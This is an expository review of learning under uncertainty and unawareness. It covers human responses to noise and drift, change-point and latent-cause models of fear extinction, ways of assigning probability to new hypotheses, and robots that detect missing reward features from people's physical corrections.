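Pulcu and Browning (2025), in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, got a different result. Their 70 participants chose between two shapes whose wins and losses varied in noise and drift. Learning rates rose with drift, but noise had no consistent effect on them. When drift was low, more noise raised learning rates. An ideal Bayesian learner given the same outcomes lowered its learning rate when noise increased. Pulcu and Browning reproduced the human pattern by making that learner's estimates of noise and drift coarser, so people may follow roughly the right rule with imprecise estimates.

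The two groups of participants may also have made different assumptions about how the world changes. *Environmental dynamics shape human learning* finds that noise has two opposing effects on learning, and that the net effect depends on which is stronger. Noise makes each error less informative, which slows learning. But it also makes large errors more common, and a learner who expects sudden jumps may mistake those errors for jumps and learn faster.

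Even the measured effect of drift on learning depends partly on the analysis. *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* says that a reversal-learning task provided the first evidence that people learn faster when reward probabilities change often. But *A nonlinear relationship between prediction errors and learning rates in human reinforcement-learning* (2025) found no significant effect of this kind when it averaged learning rates estimated trial by trial. It suggests that this may be because the numbers of stable and changeable trials were unequal.

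The largest test so far supports Piray and Daw's account of the average person. Fang and Piray (2026), in *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, repeated the bird task with 2,532 people and again found that people responded to noise and drift in opposite ways. They also identified 349 people who seemed blind to noise and 315 who seemed blind to drift. The noise-blind group scored higher than the drift-blind group on anxiety and depression, and lower on gambling and compulsive behaviour.

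The link with anxiety is less certain than the main effect. It comes from comparing groups selected for extreme responses. In the full sample, sensitivity to noise was unrelated to either set of symptoms. More anxious people did have higher learning rates overall.

### Detecting a sudden change

A Kalman filter with fixed variances corrects the same fraction of every error, however large. This works for gradual drift but not for an owner who changes their mind overnight. Bayesian change-point detection, in a form that Ryan Adams and David MacKay published in 2007, instead tracks how long the current conditions have lasted. Let r, the run length, be the number of observations since the last change, and let h be the chance of a change before each new observation. When observation x arrives, every possible run either continues or ends:

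P(r + 1) ∝ P(r) × (1 − h) × p(x | the last r observations)

P(1) ∝ h × p(x | no earlier observations)

The learner divides these values by their total so that they sum to 1. For each run length, it makes a prediction using only the data since the supposed change, and it averages these predictions.

In the earlier example, ten pushes averaged zero, the noise has a variance of 1, and new averages come from a standard normal distribution. If h is 1 in 50, a push of 4 has a 30 per cent probability of marking a change. The probability of a recent change rises to 98 per cent if the next push is also 4, and falls to 11 per cent if it is zero. The robot can therefore postpone most of the decision until the next trip.

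The effective learning rate now depends on the size of the error. The robot corrects 9 per cent of the error after a push of 1, 21 per cent after a push of 4 and 49 per cent after a push of 6. Piray and Daw describe a similar pattern in experiments by Matthew Nassar and colleagues, in which people predicted noisy numbers whose average occasionally jumped. Their learning rates were higher after jumps and larger errors, and lower in noisier blocks. *Environmental dynamics shape human learning* also found that people adjusted their learning depending on whether the average jumped or wandered.

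Change-point detection does not use data from before a change, so if the owner works at the table only on weekdays, the robot has to relearn the weekday rule every Monday.

### Updating an old cause or inferring a new one

Latent-cause theory adds a memory of earlier conditions. In the model that Samuel Gershman, David Blei and Yael Niv published in 2010, an animal assumes that each experience comes from a hidden cause with its own typical pattern of sights, sounds and outcomes. The prior over causes is the Chinese restaurant process, so the animal weighs old causes against a new one just as the robot did when it sorted pushes by cause. If the animal attributes the experience to an old cause, it revises its expectations for that cause. If it infers a new cause, it leaves the old expectations unchanged and can use them again later.

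Researchers have mainly applied latent-cause theory to extinction, in which an animal that has learned to expect a shock after a tone gradually stops freezing if the tone keeps sounding without a shock. The fear often comes back after a delay (spontaneous recovery) or after a single unexpected shock (reinstatement). A model that only weakens the link between tone and shock cannot explain why the fear returns. Under latent-cause theory, the animal has learned that a new, safe cause is active but has kept its memory of the dangerous one.

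If so, removing the shock in small steps should let the animal revise the old memory. A simplified calculation shows why. An animal receives ten shocks of intensity 1, then either no more shocks or 20 trials each at intensities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 0. Intensity varies around each cause's average with a standard deviation of 0.25. The average for a new cause has a normal prior with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, and the concentration parameter α is 1. The animal permanently assigns each experience to the more probable cause.

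| Change in shock intensity | Probability of a new cause on the first trial |
|---|---|
| 1 to 0 | 97% |
| 1 to 1/2 | 21% |
| 1/2 to 1/4 | 5% |
| 1/4 to 1/8 | 2% |
| 1/8 to 0 | 1% |

After the abrupt change, the animal infers a safe cause and still expects a shock of 0.99 from the dangerous one. After the gradual change, it infers a single cause and expects a shock of only 0.31 from it.

### Gradual extinction in rats

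Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2013) tested the prediction in *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* by changing how often shocks occurred. They gave rats three pairings of a tone with a foot shock, then played 24 tones the next day. The standard group received no more shocks. The gradual group received shocks on tones 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, so that shocks became rarer. The reverse group received the same number of shocks, but on tones 1, 6, 10, 13 and 15, so that shocks became more frequent. No rat received a shock on the last nine tones.

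One experiment tested 47 rats for fear 30 days later, and another tested 32 rats after two unexpected shocks. The table shows the percentage of time the rats spent freezing during the tone.

| Group | End of extinction | 30 days later | End of extinction | After unexpected shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24 | 28 | 13 | 54 |
| Gradual | 30 | 22 | 26 | 32 |
| Reverse | 27 | 34 | 23 | 56 |

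The effect was much larger after the unexpected shocks than after the delay. In a 2021 *Corrigendum*, Gershman and colleagues removed a rat they had included by mistake. They also reported that both the gradual and reverse groups had frozen more the day after extinction than at its end. The main result did not change.

Kennedy, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain*, reduced the strength of the shocks instead, from 0.8 milliamps to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 over several days. Two weeks later, rats in the gradual group froze less than rats in the standard group (eight rats per group). In a second experiment, the difference was significant after an unexpected shock but not after two weeks. In a third, the benefit depended on reducing the shocks progressively; the same weak shocks in a scrambled order were not enough.

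These experiments are small, but two laboratories using different methods found that the order of the shocks matters. In an earlier study of rabbits, however, fear-like responses recovered even after gradual reductions in intensity. Gershman and colleagues suggest that equal steps in intensity may not feel equal to the animal.

### Mixed results in people

The effect has been harder to find in people. Shiban, Wittmann and colleagues (2015), in *Gradual extinction reduces reinstatement*, studied 31 people and reported that gradual extinction reduced the return of the startle response. They found no difference between the groups during extinction. But Wang, Luck and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of gradual extinction training*, argue that the groups' startle responses already differed by the end of extinction, before the test. They also describe three experiments, with 107, 157 and 75 participants,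 in which another team found no benefit from gradual extinction.

Wang and colleagues then gave 108 people the same schedule of shocks that Gershman and colleagues had used with rats. Responses never extinguished in the gradual and reverse groups, so the experiment could not test whether they would return. Participants' ratings suggest that some may have noticed the pattern and kept expecting another shock. If so, they had inferred a cause that the simple model leaves out.

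Latent-cause theory and Piray and Daw's model also differ on why extinction takes longer after unreliable rewards or shocks. Piray and Daw attribute it to the animal's high estimate of noise. Gershman and colleagues suggest that the animal may not notice that conditions have changed, and so attributes both training and extinction to one cause. If they are right, unreliable shocks during training should also reduce the return of fear after extinction. A high estimate of noise alone does not imply this.

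### Returning to an old skill

Experiments on movement also test whether learners keep old memories. James Heald, Máté Lengyel and Daniel Wolpert (2021) studied people who reached for targets while a robotic handle pushed their hand sideways. People learn to push back, and after brief training with the opposite force they appear to lose the first skill. But when the handle then prevents any sideways error, they start compensating for the first force again.

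Heald and colleagues explain this with a model that stores a separate memory for each context and continually estimates which context is active. On each trial, the learner updates each memory in proportion to the probability that its context is active. Someone can therefore seem to learn quickly when they have only recognised a familiar context. A robot that measured its learning rate from behaviour alone could likewise mistake recognition for learning.

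### Whether a rational learner would miss a gradual change

Gershman and colleagues point out that an animal is correct to infer a new cause during standard extinction, because the experimenter has changed the rule. The rule has changed just as much by the end of gradual extinction, but in the simplified calculation the animal missed this because it never reconsidered which causes it had assigned to earlier trials. Given all 90 trials, a grouping that gives the ten original shocks their own cause is about 13,000 times more probable than one that assigns every trial to the same cause.

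The order of the shocks raises a similar problem. The Chinese restaurant process ignores order, and gradual and reverse extinction both include five shocks in 24 tones, so a learner that applied the process perfectly would expect the same from the next tone after either procedure. The rats behaved differently after the two procedures. They may have assigned each experience to a cause as it arrived, or assumed that causes persist or drift over time.

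It can be rational to assume drift if the world changes gradually. An agent saves memory and computation by assigning each new experience to a cause immediately, but a series of small changes can then mislead it. If the owner's pushes shifted a little each week, a robot that learned this way could lose a useful concept without ever encountering a large surprise. To prevent this, the robot could keep some old records and periodically test whether one cause still explains them all.

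## Where candidate concepts come from and how much probability they get

An agent that rechecks its old records still needs a candidate concept to test. A Bayes factor can compare a model that includes tilt with one that doesn't, but only after someone has thought of tilt. The agent must then decide how much probability to give the new hypothesis and which old ones to take it from.

### Holding probability in reserve

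One approach is to reserve some probability for hypotheses nobody has thought of yet. In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony proposed that scientists do this with a catch-all hypothesis. Another philosopher, Wesley Salmon, objected that a catch-all has no definite likelihood, which was also the problem with the robot's "none of the above".

Suppose the catch-all has a prior of 1 per cent, and the robot's specific hypotheses give a certain push a probability of 0.1. If the catch-all's likelihood could be anything from 0 to 1, its posterior after the push could be anything from 0 to 9 per cent. After ten such pushes, the range widens to between 0 and almost 100 per cent, so more evidence makes the answer less definite. Salmon suggested comparing only the specific hypotheses with each other, because the catch-all then drops out of the calculation, but this comparison can't show that all of them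 are wrong.

It is easier to estimate how often something new will turn up. The statistician I. J. Good published a method in 1953 that he credited to Alan Turing. If an agent has made N observations, and n₁ kinds of thing have appeared exactly once, the Good-Turing estimate is

P(next observation is of an unseen kind) ≈ n₁ / N

Suppose the robot has traced 20 pushes to their causes. Nine were about tilt, six about the laptop and three about a full cup. One came when a child reached for the cup, and one when the cat was on the table. Two causes have appeared exactly once, so the chance that the next push has a new cause is about 2/20, or 10 per cent.

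This works because each push can be compared with the other 19 to see whether its cause appears among them. Only the causes "child" and "cat" do not, so 2 of the 20 pushes would have been new to a robot that had seen all the others. The Chinese restaurant process with α = 1 would give a new cause a probability of 1/21, or about 5 per cent, after any 20 pushes, but the Good-Turing estimate rises when the record contains many one-off causes.

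The estimate is rough because there are so few pushes. One more one-off cause would raise it to about 15 per cent, and one fewer would lower it to about 5 per cent. It also assumes that the mix of causes stays the same and that the robot recognises a new cause when it meets one. A robot with no variable for tilt might attribute all nine tilt pushes to the table and never count them as new. Even a good estimate measures only how often new causes appear, so the catch-all still has no definite likelihood.

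### Keeping the old ratios

Once someone names a new possibility, the agent can take its probability from the old ones in proportion. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, develop this idea for growing awareness, in which people come to consider possibilities they had never thought of. If the new possibility gets a share s, each old hypothesis keeps the rest of its probability:

new probability = (1 − s) × old probability

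Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to the owner caring about the table and 0.4 to the owner caring about the laptop. It then learns of a new concept, tilt, and assigns 0.2 to the owner caring about that. The old hypotheses drop to 0.48 and 0.32, so the first is still 1.5 times as probable as the second. The rule is called reverse Bayesianism because ordinary updating undoes it. If the robot later rules out tilt, it divides the other two probabilities by 0.8 and returns to 0.6 and 0.4.

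The economists Karni and Vierø base their theory on axioms about choice. One requires that a person's ranking of lotteries stay the same whatever other acts the person is considering. The rule fixes the ratios between old hypotheses but does not determine s, and the robot's 0.2 was an assumption.

In later work, Karni and Vierø (2016) model people who expect to discover consequences they cannot yet imagine. The model represents how likely a person thinks such a discovery is and how good or bad they expect it to be, though there may be nothing to discover. An agent modeled this way reserves some probability for consequences it cannot yet imagine, and this affects its choices. For example, an agent that expects unpleasant discoveries might avoid unfamiliar actions.

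### When a discovery changes the old ratios

The philosopher Anna Mahtani describes a case in which nobody could keep all the old ratios between probabilities. A guest in a shared flat hears someone singing in the shower. The guest knows of two residents, the landlord and a tenant called Bob, and gives each a 0.5 probability of being the singer. The probability that a tenant is singing is also 0.5, because Bob is the only tenant the guest has thought of.

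The guest then realizes that there might be a second tenant, and gives a probability of 0.2 to that tenant being the singer. Keeping the landlord and Bob equally probable gives them 0.4 each. But the probability that a tenant is singing is now 0.6, so it no longer equals the landlord's. The guest can keep both ratios only by giving the second tenant zero probability.

One reply is to apply the rule only to the most specific possibilities, such as Bob singing, because "a tenant" now covers more people than before. But the result then depends on which descriptions the agent treats as basic. A guest who had thought only in terms of "the landlord" and "a tenant" could just as reasonably leave each at 0.5 and split the tenant's 0.5 into 0.3 for Bob and 0.2 for the other tenant.

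The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson give an example in which discovering a new hypothesis bears on the old ones. Someone sees their partner enter a friend's house on an evening when the partner had claimed to be working late. They suspect an affair until another friend suggests that the two may be planning a surprise party.

Suppose an affair has a prior of 0.1 and an innocent friendship 0.9, and a secret visit has a probability of 0.5 under the first and 0.01 under the second. The visit raises the probability of an affair to 85 per cent. After the suggestion, the person realises that innocent friends do sometimes meet in secret, and raises the probability of a secret visit under friendship to 0.1. The probability of an affair falls to 36 per cent, and the ratio between the probabilities of the two old hypotheses changes by a factor of ten.

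Defenders of the rule can reply that the person also learned something, such as that a sensible friend finds a party plausible. The person could then keep the old ratios when becoming aware of the new possibility, and afterwards apply Bayes' rule to what they learned. But the calculation above uses no new evidence. The suggestion changed how well an old hypothesis explained an old observation. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that the rule holds only under the assumptions its advocates make, and that rationality doesn't require it in general.

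An agent that has kept its records can avoid much of this trouble by recalculating every likelihood with the larger model. Scaling the old probabilities is a reasonable shortcut when the records are gone, or when the new concept doesn't change what the old hypotheses predict.

Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn's open-minded Bayesianism combines the ratio rule with a catch-all. The agent includes the catch-all from the start but assigns it a set of possible probabilities instead of a single number. When someone proposes a new theory, the agent splits the catch-all into the new hypothesis and a smaller catch-all. The old hypotheses keep their probability ratios, and evidence the agent already has can support the new one.

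For example, suppose the robot gives the table and laptop hypotheses prior weights of 0.4 each and tilt 0.2, ignoring what remains of the catch-all. Its past pushes have a probability of 0.1 under the table hypothesis, 0.05 under the laptop hypothesis and 0.6 under tilt, so the posteriors are 22, 11 and 67 per cent. The old evidence alone puts tilt well ahead, despite its lower prior, and the table stays twice as probable as the laptop. This update is sensible if the old likelihoods were right, but, as in the surprise party example, a new idea can also reveal that they were wrong.

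### Searching for an unknown action

An agent may also be unaware of an action it could take. In *MDPs with Unawareness*, Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2014) study when searching can make up for this. They add an "explore" action to a Markov decision process. Exploring leaves the state unchanged but may reveal a new action. If one action is still undiscovered, let D(t) be the chance of finding it on attempt t after t − 1 failures.

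If the sum D(1) + D(2) + D(3) + … is infinite, there is an algorithm that learns to act almost as well as possible. If the sum is finite, no algorithm can guarantee this, provided that no single attempt is certain to succeed and the missing action would improve on what the agent can already do.

In their example, D(t) = 1/(t + 1)². The chance that the first t attempts all fail is

(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × … × (1 − 1/(t + 1)²) = (t + 2) / (2(t + 1))

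The probability that the agent has not found the action is 75 per cent after one attempt and 55 per cent after ten, and it stays above 50 per cent however long the agent searches. The agent in this example knows that exactly one action is missing and how much reward it brings, but this knowledge does not improve its chances.

The table compares this with slower declines.

| Chance of success on attempt t | Attempts for a 99% chance of success |
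|---|---|
| Always 1/20 | 90 |
| 1/(t + 1) | 99 |
| Falls so that the sum grows as log(log t + 1) | About 10⁴³ |
| 1/(t + 1)² | Impossible |

In the third case the agent can succeed in principle, but the time it needs grows exponentially as it demands more certainty. Halpern and colleagues also give an algorithm for deciding when to stop exploring, which the agent can use without knowing how many actions exist. For N states and a permitted failure rate δ, the agent explores each state until the sum of the chances reaches ln(4N/δ), then treats that state's list of actions as complete. With ten states, a 5 per cent failure rate and a constant chance of 1/20, the agent makes 134 attempts per state.

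The agent does need to know D, which is a demanding requirement. Halpern and colleagues suggest that the chance of discovery should rise with each failure for someone searching a new phone for its power button, because fewer places remain to look, and fall for a mathematician looking for a proof, because it becomes more likely that there is none. If an agent tries random combinations from a known, finite set of controls, the chance is constant and searching works well. If the chance is close to zero, as it was for the farming agent that had never heard of fungicide, the agent does better to ask someone.

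### Learning variables from an expert

*Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) describes a learner that can question an expert who knows the whole problem and watches the learner work. The learner represents each state of the world by the values of several variables, and it may begin without some of the variables and actions it needs.

The expert steps in when some time has passed since its last advice and the learner has either lost too much reward or taken too long to finish a task. The expert then names an action that would have been better, possibly one the learner didn't know about. To keep the advice short, the expert doesn't list everything that made the action better, so the learner assumes the advice applies whenever the variables it knows have the same values.

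This assumption can lead to contradictions, which the learner uses to find missing variables. Suppose the expert recommends fetching an umbrella on one trip but advises against it on another that looks identical to the learner. The learner asks which variable differed, and the expert might answer that it was raining on only one of the trips. The learner also asks for a variable when two states that look identical bring different rewards.

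These triggers work because Innes and Lascarides assume that the expert is never wrong and that the reward depends only on the current state, without noise or change over time. Under those conditions, a single unexplained difference in reward proves that a variable is missing. If rewards were noisy, the same learner would ask for a new variable after every fluctuation, so it would first need to test whether the differences have a pattern.

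When the learner hears of a new variable, it has to revise its beliefs about which variables influence which. For each possible set of influences, it keeps a share 1 − ρ of the old probability for that set and gives the remaining share ρ to the same set with the new variable added. With ρ = 0.1, suppose the learner had given 0.6 to the hypothesis that time of day influences the pushes and 0.4 to the laptop. After hearing of fullness, it assigns these probabilities:

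| Influences on the pushes | Probability |
|---|---|
| Time of day | 0.54 |
| Laptop | 0.36 |
| Time of day and fullness | 0.06 |
| Laptop and fullness | 0.04 |

This keeps the old ratios, as reverse Bayesianism recommends, and has the same weakness. Suppose time of day had seemed to matter only because the owner drinks coffee in the morning, and fullness alone influences the pushes. The hypothesis that says so inherits its probability from the old hypothesis that nothing influences the pushes, which the earlier data had almost ruled out. If the old hypothesis was down to 0.001, fullness alone starts at 0.0001, which makes it 600 times less probable than fullness together with time of day. The harm to predictions should be small, because the learner can still find out, with more data, that time of day makes no difference when the cup's fullness is known.

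The learner can't go back and see how full the cup was on earlier trips. It could test the hypotheses that include fullness against recent trips only and the others against the whole record, but Innes and Lascarides note that such comparisons tend to favour whichever model is tested on less data. Their learner instead discards its old counts and uses a summary of what it had learned as a prior for new data.

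Innes and Lascarides tested the method on a simulated robot that buys coffee for its owner and gets wet if it goes out in the rain without an umbrella. The robot began with one of the six variables and one of the four actions, and learned the best policy. A version that forgot what it had learned whenever it discovered something also learned the best policy, but took longer. With a more tolerant expert, the robot typically never learned that it could fetch an umbrella, because it already performed well enough to avoid correction. The method also worked on a factory problem with 14 variables and 14 actions, where the learner began with one variable and four actions.

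In their earlier work on single decisions, Innes and colleagues measured how much each part of such a method contributes. They generated ten random problems with 21 yes-or-no variables each and usually started the learner with only two of them. The expert could introduce at most one unfamiliar variable per message. The table shows how much less reward per decision the final policy earned than the best policy, on the problems where the standard learner did best and worst. Rewards ranged from 0 to 50.

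| Learner | Loss, best case | Loss, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| Never expands | 1.85 | 3.05 |
| Expands but forgets old beliefs | 0.78 | 1.44 |
| Expands without preferring simple models | 1.21 | 1.30 |
| Knows all 21 variables from the start | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Expansion clearly improved the final policy. But over the whole training period, the standard learner earned at most 0.7 per cent more reward than the one that never expanded, partly because it lost a chance to act each time the expert sent a message. The learner that knew every variable from the start had the best policy but often needed three to eight times as much computing time. The learner with no preference for simple models ran out of time or memory in most runs.

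A learner can also do without some of the true concepts. In one run of the barley problem, the learner never discovered weeds or insect infestation, and it compensated by linking the number of insects directly to the crop yield. Learners in this experiment still reached nearly optimal policies on average.

### Language models as proposers

An infallible expert is rarely available, though a robot's owner may be able to teach it a concept directly. Suggestions are easier to get from a language model, because its training text covers far more concepts than a robot's designer could list. *FLYAOC* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models can detect that an ontology lacks a concept. In the test, agents read scientific papers about fruit-fly genes and describe what each gene does, using terms from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary that biologists maintain.

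In one experiment, some rare terms, which accounted for 124 of the 770 correct pairs of gene and term, were hidden from the agent. The agent could not find or use a hidden term's official label, but it could choose another term or describe the missing concept in its own words.

The agent recovered 48.4 per cent of the hidden pairs, compared with 55.4 per cent of the 646 pairs whose terms remained available. The gap is small partly because the score gives partial credit for related terms. Much of the credit came from choices such as "heart development" where the hidden term was "adult heart development". The agent wrote only 49 descriptions of its own. A second language model matched 44 of them to some term in the full ontology, but only 6 of those matches were exactly the hidden term. The average similarity to the hidden terms was 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1.

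The agent usually found the right area of biology but rarely identified the missing concept. This is a poor result, because the Gene Ontology is public and the model had probably seen many of the hidden terms in training. Zhang and colleagues ran this experiment only with GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, so stronger models may do better. The result also fits their broader finding that agents often read the right papers but choose terms at the wrong level of detail. A household robot would make a similar mistake if it filed every push about tilt under "safety", which is true but doesn't help it decide how to hold the cup.

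Language models have done better when they describe many examples and another program groups them. In *Event Ontology Expansion via LLM-Based Conceptualization*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for new types of event in text. An older method compares the words that report each event and their context, so it may group "launched" with "merged" because both appear near company names. Ren and colleagues had a language model write a short name, such as "Start Company", and a description for the type of event in each sentence. Their system combines these descriptions with the original text, groups similar events and places each group under a broader type in the existing ontology.

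The grouping was tested on three collections of text. The score combines how pure each group is with how completely it captures a true type, and a perfect score is 100.

| Collection | Earlier method | With generated descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | 75.1 | 83.3 |
| ERE | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| MAVEN | 39.4 | 51.7 |

These scores aren't comparable with the recall figures for gene terms, because the event system saw many examples of each new type, was told in advance how many new types there were, and didn't have to name a group exactly for it to count as correct. In the gene experiment, each hidden term came from a single paper and the agent had to notice that something was missing, which is closer to the position of a robot that doesn't know whether it lacks a concept.

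A proposer that is often wrong can still be useful if something else checks its suggestions. *OGDA* (Zhang, Tsang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two agents that build an ontology for a large collection of data files. One proposes concepts and the links between them, and the other designs and runs tests of each proposal on the data. When a proposal is rejected, the system keeps a short note about what went wrong. A third agent then uses the ontology to answer questions. On one benchmark, its answers scored 3 to 11 points higher than the best rival system's, depending on the language model. The system includes other changes, such as a rule that limits which files the third agent may read, so these scores don't show how much the checking contributed.

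The household robot could likewise use a language model to suggest variables and a Bayes factor or description length to test them. The usual penalty for searching through many candidates still applies. If the language model was given the robot's errors, the robot should test the suggestions only on later trips.

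## When a person's correction does not fit the robot's model

When an owner pushes a household robot's arm, the push may be the only hint the robot gets that it lacks a concept. A push is harder to use than a variable suggested by a language model, because it comes without a name. The robot has to work out whether any feature it knows could explain the push, and then decide whether to ignore it, ask about it or add a feature.

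### How sharply a person chooses

Researchers who build robots that learn from people usually treat the reward, a score for how well a path suits the person, as a weighted sum of features:

R(path) = θ₁Φ₁(path) + θ₂Φ₂(path) + …

Here Φ₁ might be closeness to the table, added up along the path, and θ₁ is how much the owner cares about it. People don't always choose the best path, so the standard model only makes better paths more likely:

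P(path | θ, β) = exp(β R(path)) / Σ exp(β R(path′))

The sum covers every path the person could have chosen. The number β sets how strongly the person's choices depend on the reward. If two paths differ in reward by 1, the person picks the better one 50 per cent of the time when β is 0, 73 per cent when β is 1 and 95 per cent when β is 3.

Designers usually fix β in advance. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) had the robot estimate it instead, an idea they took from work on predicting how pedestrians move. If the person's behaviour looks haphazard under every weighting the robot can express, the best estimate of β will be low for all of them, which suggests that no known feature explains the behaviour. In their 2020 paper, Bobu and colleagues gave the general rule, which updates a joint belief b about the weights and β:

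b′(θ, β) ∝ P(path | θ, β) × b(θ, β)

Suppose there are ten possible paths. Under weighting T, only the table matters, so path A has a reward of 1, path C has 0.3 because it happens to run fairly low, and the others have 0. Under weighting L, only the laptop matters, so path B has a reward of 1 and the others have 0. The owner wants the cup level and chooses path C on three trips. The robot considers β = 3 and β = 0, and gives each of the four combinations of weighting and β a prior of 0.25.

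| Weighting and β | Probability of path C on one trip | Posterior after three trips |
|---|---|---|
| T, β = 3 | 0.081 | 20% |
| L, β = 3 | 0.034 | 2% |
| T, β = 0 | 0.1 | 39% |
| L, β = 0 | 0.1 | 39% |

The robot is now 78 per cent sure that β is 0, and its probability that the owner cares about the table (T) has risen only from 50 to 59 per cent. With β fixed at 3, that probability would have risen to 93 per cent. The robot can still learn from choices it can explain when it updates β and T jointly. If the owner had chosen path A three times, the robot would be 99 per cent sure of T with β = 3.

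When β is 0, every path is equally probable whatever the weights. The robot can therefore use β = 0 as a form of "none of the above" and calculate its likelihood, which depends on the paths it considers possible. For a real arm, Bobu and colleagues sampled 1,500 paths by optimising random weightings of the known features. They say this worked well in practice but has no theoretical justification.

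The joint update also needs a fixed scale for the weights. Only the product of β and θ enters the formula, so doubling every weight and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and β cannot be interpreted on its own. Bobu and colleagues therefore require each weight vector to have unit length, meaning that the squared weights add up to 1. They let each of three weights be 0, 0.5 or 1 before rescaling, which gives 19 distinct weightings, and combine these with nine values of β from 0.01 to 100.

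### Twelve people demonstrate a task

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide the coffee-carrying arm by hand. The robot had its usual features for efficiency, the table and the laptop. Participants demonstrated one goal at a time, and the robot did not always have a feature for that goal.

| Goal | Feature known? | Inference from one demonstration | Inference from all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
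| Avoid the laptop | Yes | Correct weights and high β in 10 of 12 cases | Correct weights, β about 1 |
| Avoid the person's body | No | No clear weighting, lowest β | The same, more strongly |
| Avoid the body, from another starting point | No | Laptop with high β in some cases, lowest β in others | Fairly low β, laptop slightly ahead |
| Stay close to the table | Yes | Several plausible weightings | Correct weights, reasonably high β |

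The method worked as intended for the first two goals, although two careless demonstrations near the laptop were enough to lower the combined β to about 1, out of a possible 100. Changing the starting point meant that some paths that avoided the person's body also stayed away from the laptop, and the robot wrongly became confident that the laptop was the reason for them. Demonstrations that ignored the laptop only partly corrected this.

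The table feature caused the opposite problem. The robot added up the distance from the table along the whole path, so the ideal demonstration was to lower the cup to table height at once and keep it there. Most people lowered it gradually, which seemed more natural to them, so their demonstrations looked noisy even though the robot had the right feature.

### Estimating β from a single push

A robot has time to compare many weightings after a full demonstration, but it must respond to a push immediately. Bobu and colleagues avoid the joint calculation by measuring the person's effort. The robot works out how the push u changed its features, then finds u\*, the gentlest push that would have changed them by the same amount. If the person pushed much harder than necessary, they were probably trying to achieve something other than that change.

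In this model the person also dislikes effort, at a rate λ. For a push with k dimensions, the log-likelihood of β is, apart from a constant,

(k/2) log β − βλ(|u|² − |u\*|²)

Setting its slope to zero gives the estimate

β̂ = k / (2λ(|u|² − |u\*|²))

Suppose k = 3 and λ = 1, and the owner presses the arm down with a force of 0.5 and sideways with a force of 0.71. If the only known feature that changes is distance from the table, the downward force alone would have produced the same change. The excess effort is 0.71², or about 0.5, so β̂ is about 3. If the sideways force is 2.45 instead, the excess is about 6 and β̂ falls to 0.25.

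The size of β̂ depends on λ, so the robot needs examples to learn which values count as low. Bobu and colleagues collected single pushes from 12 more people, who deliberately corrected the cup's angle, its distance from the table or its distance from the person. They calculated β̂ as if the robot knew about some of these features and not others. The estimates were significantly higher when the robot had the relevant feature. Even when it lacked that feature, the pushes noticeably changed the features it did have, which is why learning from every push leads to errors.

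The robot can use these examples to calculate the probability that a known feature explains a new push. If a β̂ of 0.25 is five times as common among unexplained pushes as among explained ones, and both kinds are equally likely beforehand, that probability is 1/6. The robot then changes its weights by roughly a sixth of the usual amount. The exact fraction also depends on how well the changed path fits each explanation.

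### A test with live corrections

Another 12 participants corrected an arm that learned as they pushed. In some tasks the arm carried the cup too high, and in others it held the cup at the wrong angle. Each participant worked with a robot that estimated β and with one that kept β fixed, without knowing how either worked. The experimenters showed every participant the path to teach so that the error could be measured.

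One main measure was regret, the difference in features between the desired path and the actual one. The other was the distance the weights moved during learning, which showed whether the robot kept changing its estimate back and forth.

| Measure | Robot lacked the feature | Robot had the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | Lower with estimated β (p = 0.001) | No significant difference (p > 0.99) |
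| Movement of the weights | Less with estimated β (p = 0.0025) | No significant difference (p = 0.16) |

Participants also reported less unintended learning when the robot estimated β, but no clear difference in how well it completed or understood the task. One would expect both results from a method that protects what the robot has already learned. The robot still couldn't learn to hold the cup upright when it had no feature for the cup's angle. A study of twelve people is also too small to show that estimating β does no harm when the robot's features are adequate.

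### Why β can mislead

Bobu and colleagues admit two basic limits. One is that a robot with many features may find a weighting that explains almost any single input, and so mistake a missing feature for slight noise. Suppose pushes have three dimensions and the robot has three features that respond to them independently. Then only one push can produce any given combination of feature changes, so the excess effort is always zero and every push looks perfectly explained.

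In practice, Bobu and colleagues calculate β̂ for one feature at a time, because people often change several features by accident. This avoids the extreme case but doesn't remove the problem. They expect the robot to need many varied inputs, since a false explanation that fits one correction is unlikely to fit them all.

The other limit is that a low β can result from either a missing feature or a wrong model of the person. The owner may be clumsy, find the arm awkward to move, or understand "close to the table" differently from the designer. A stumble also produces a low β. A low β therefore shows that the robot's model explains a push badly, but the robot still has to decide whether to treat the push as noise or add a new concept. It could keep the unexplained pushes and test them for a pattern, as it would with any other residuals.

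### Ignoring, asking or expanding

The 2020 paper suggests different responses for different settings. A robot that assists someone at close quarters might discard a correction it can't explain and continue its task. A robot that shares a task with someone, such as carrying a table, might stop and ask for clarification when the most probable β is below a threshold under every weighting. A robot could also weight the known parts of the task by β when planning, to prioritize what it understands best.

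Ignoring a push does little harm if the owner stumbled, but if the owner had a reason, they will have to push again on every trip. Asking takes some of the owner's time. The threshold should therefore depend on how much harm each mistake would do, as it does when choosing between two models. But asking only helps if the robot can use the answer, and a robot with no feature for tilt cannot do much with the word "tilt".

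*Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, or FERL (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021), introduced a way for a person to teach the missing feature directly. When β̂ falls below the threshold, the robot asks for several feature traces. In each one, the person moves the arm from a position where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach distance from a laptop, they might start with the arm above the laptop and move it outwards, then repeat this in other directions and from other heights.

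A small neural network learns a function φ that gives each state of the arm a value from 0 to 1. It uses the order of the states in each trace. The probability that the person would rank state s above state s′ is

P(s > s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

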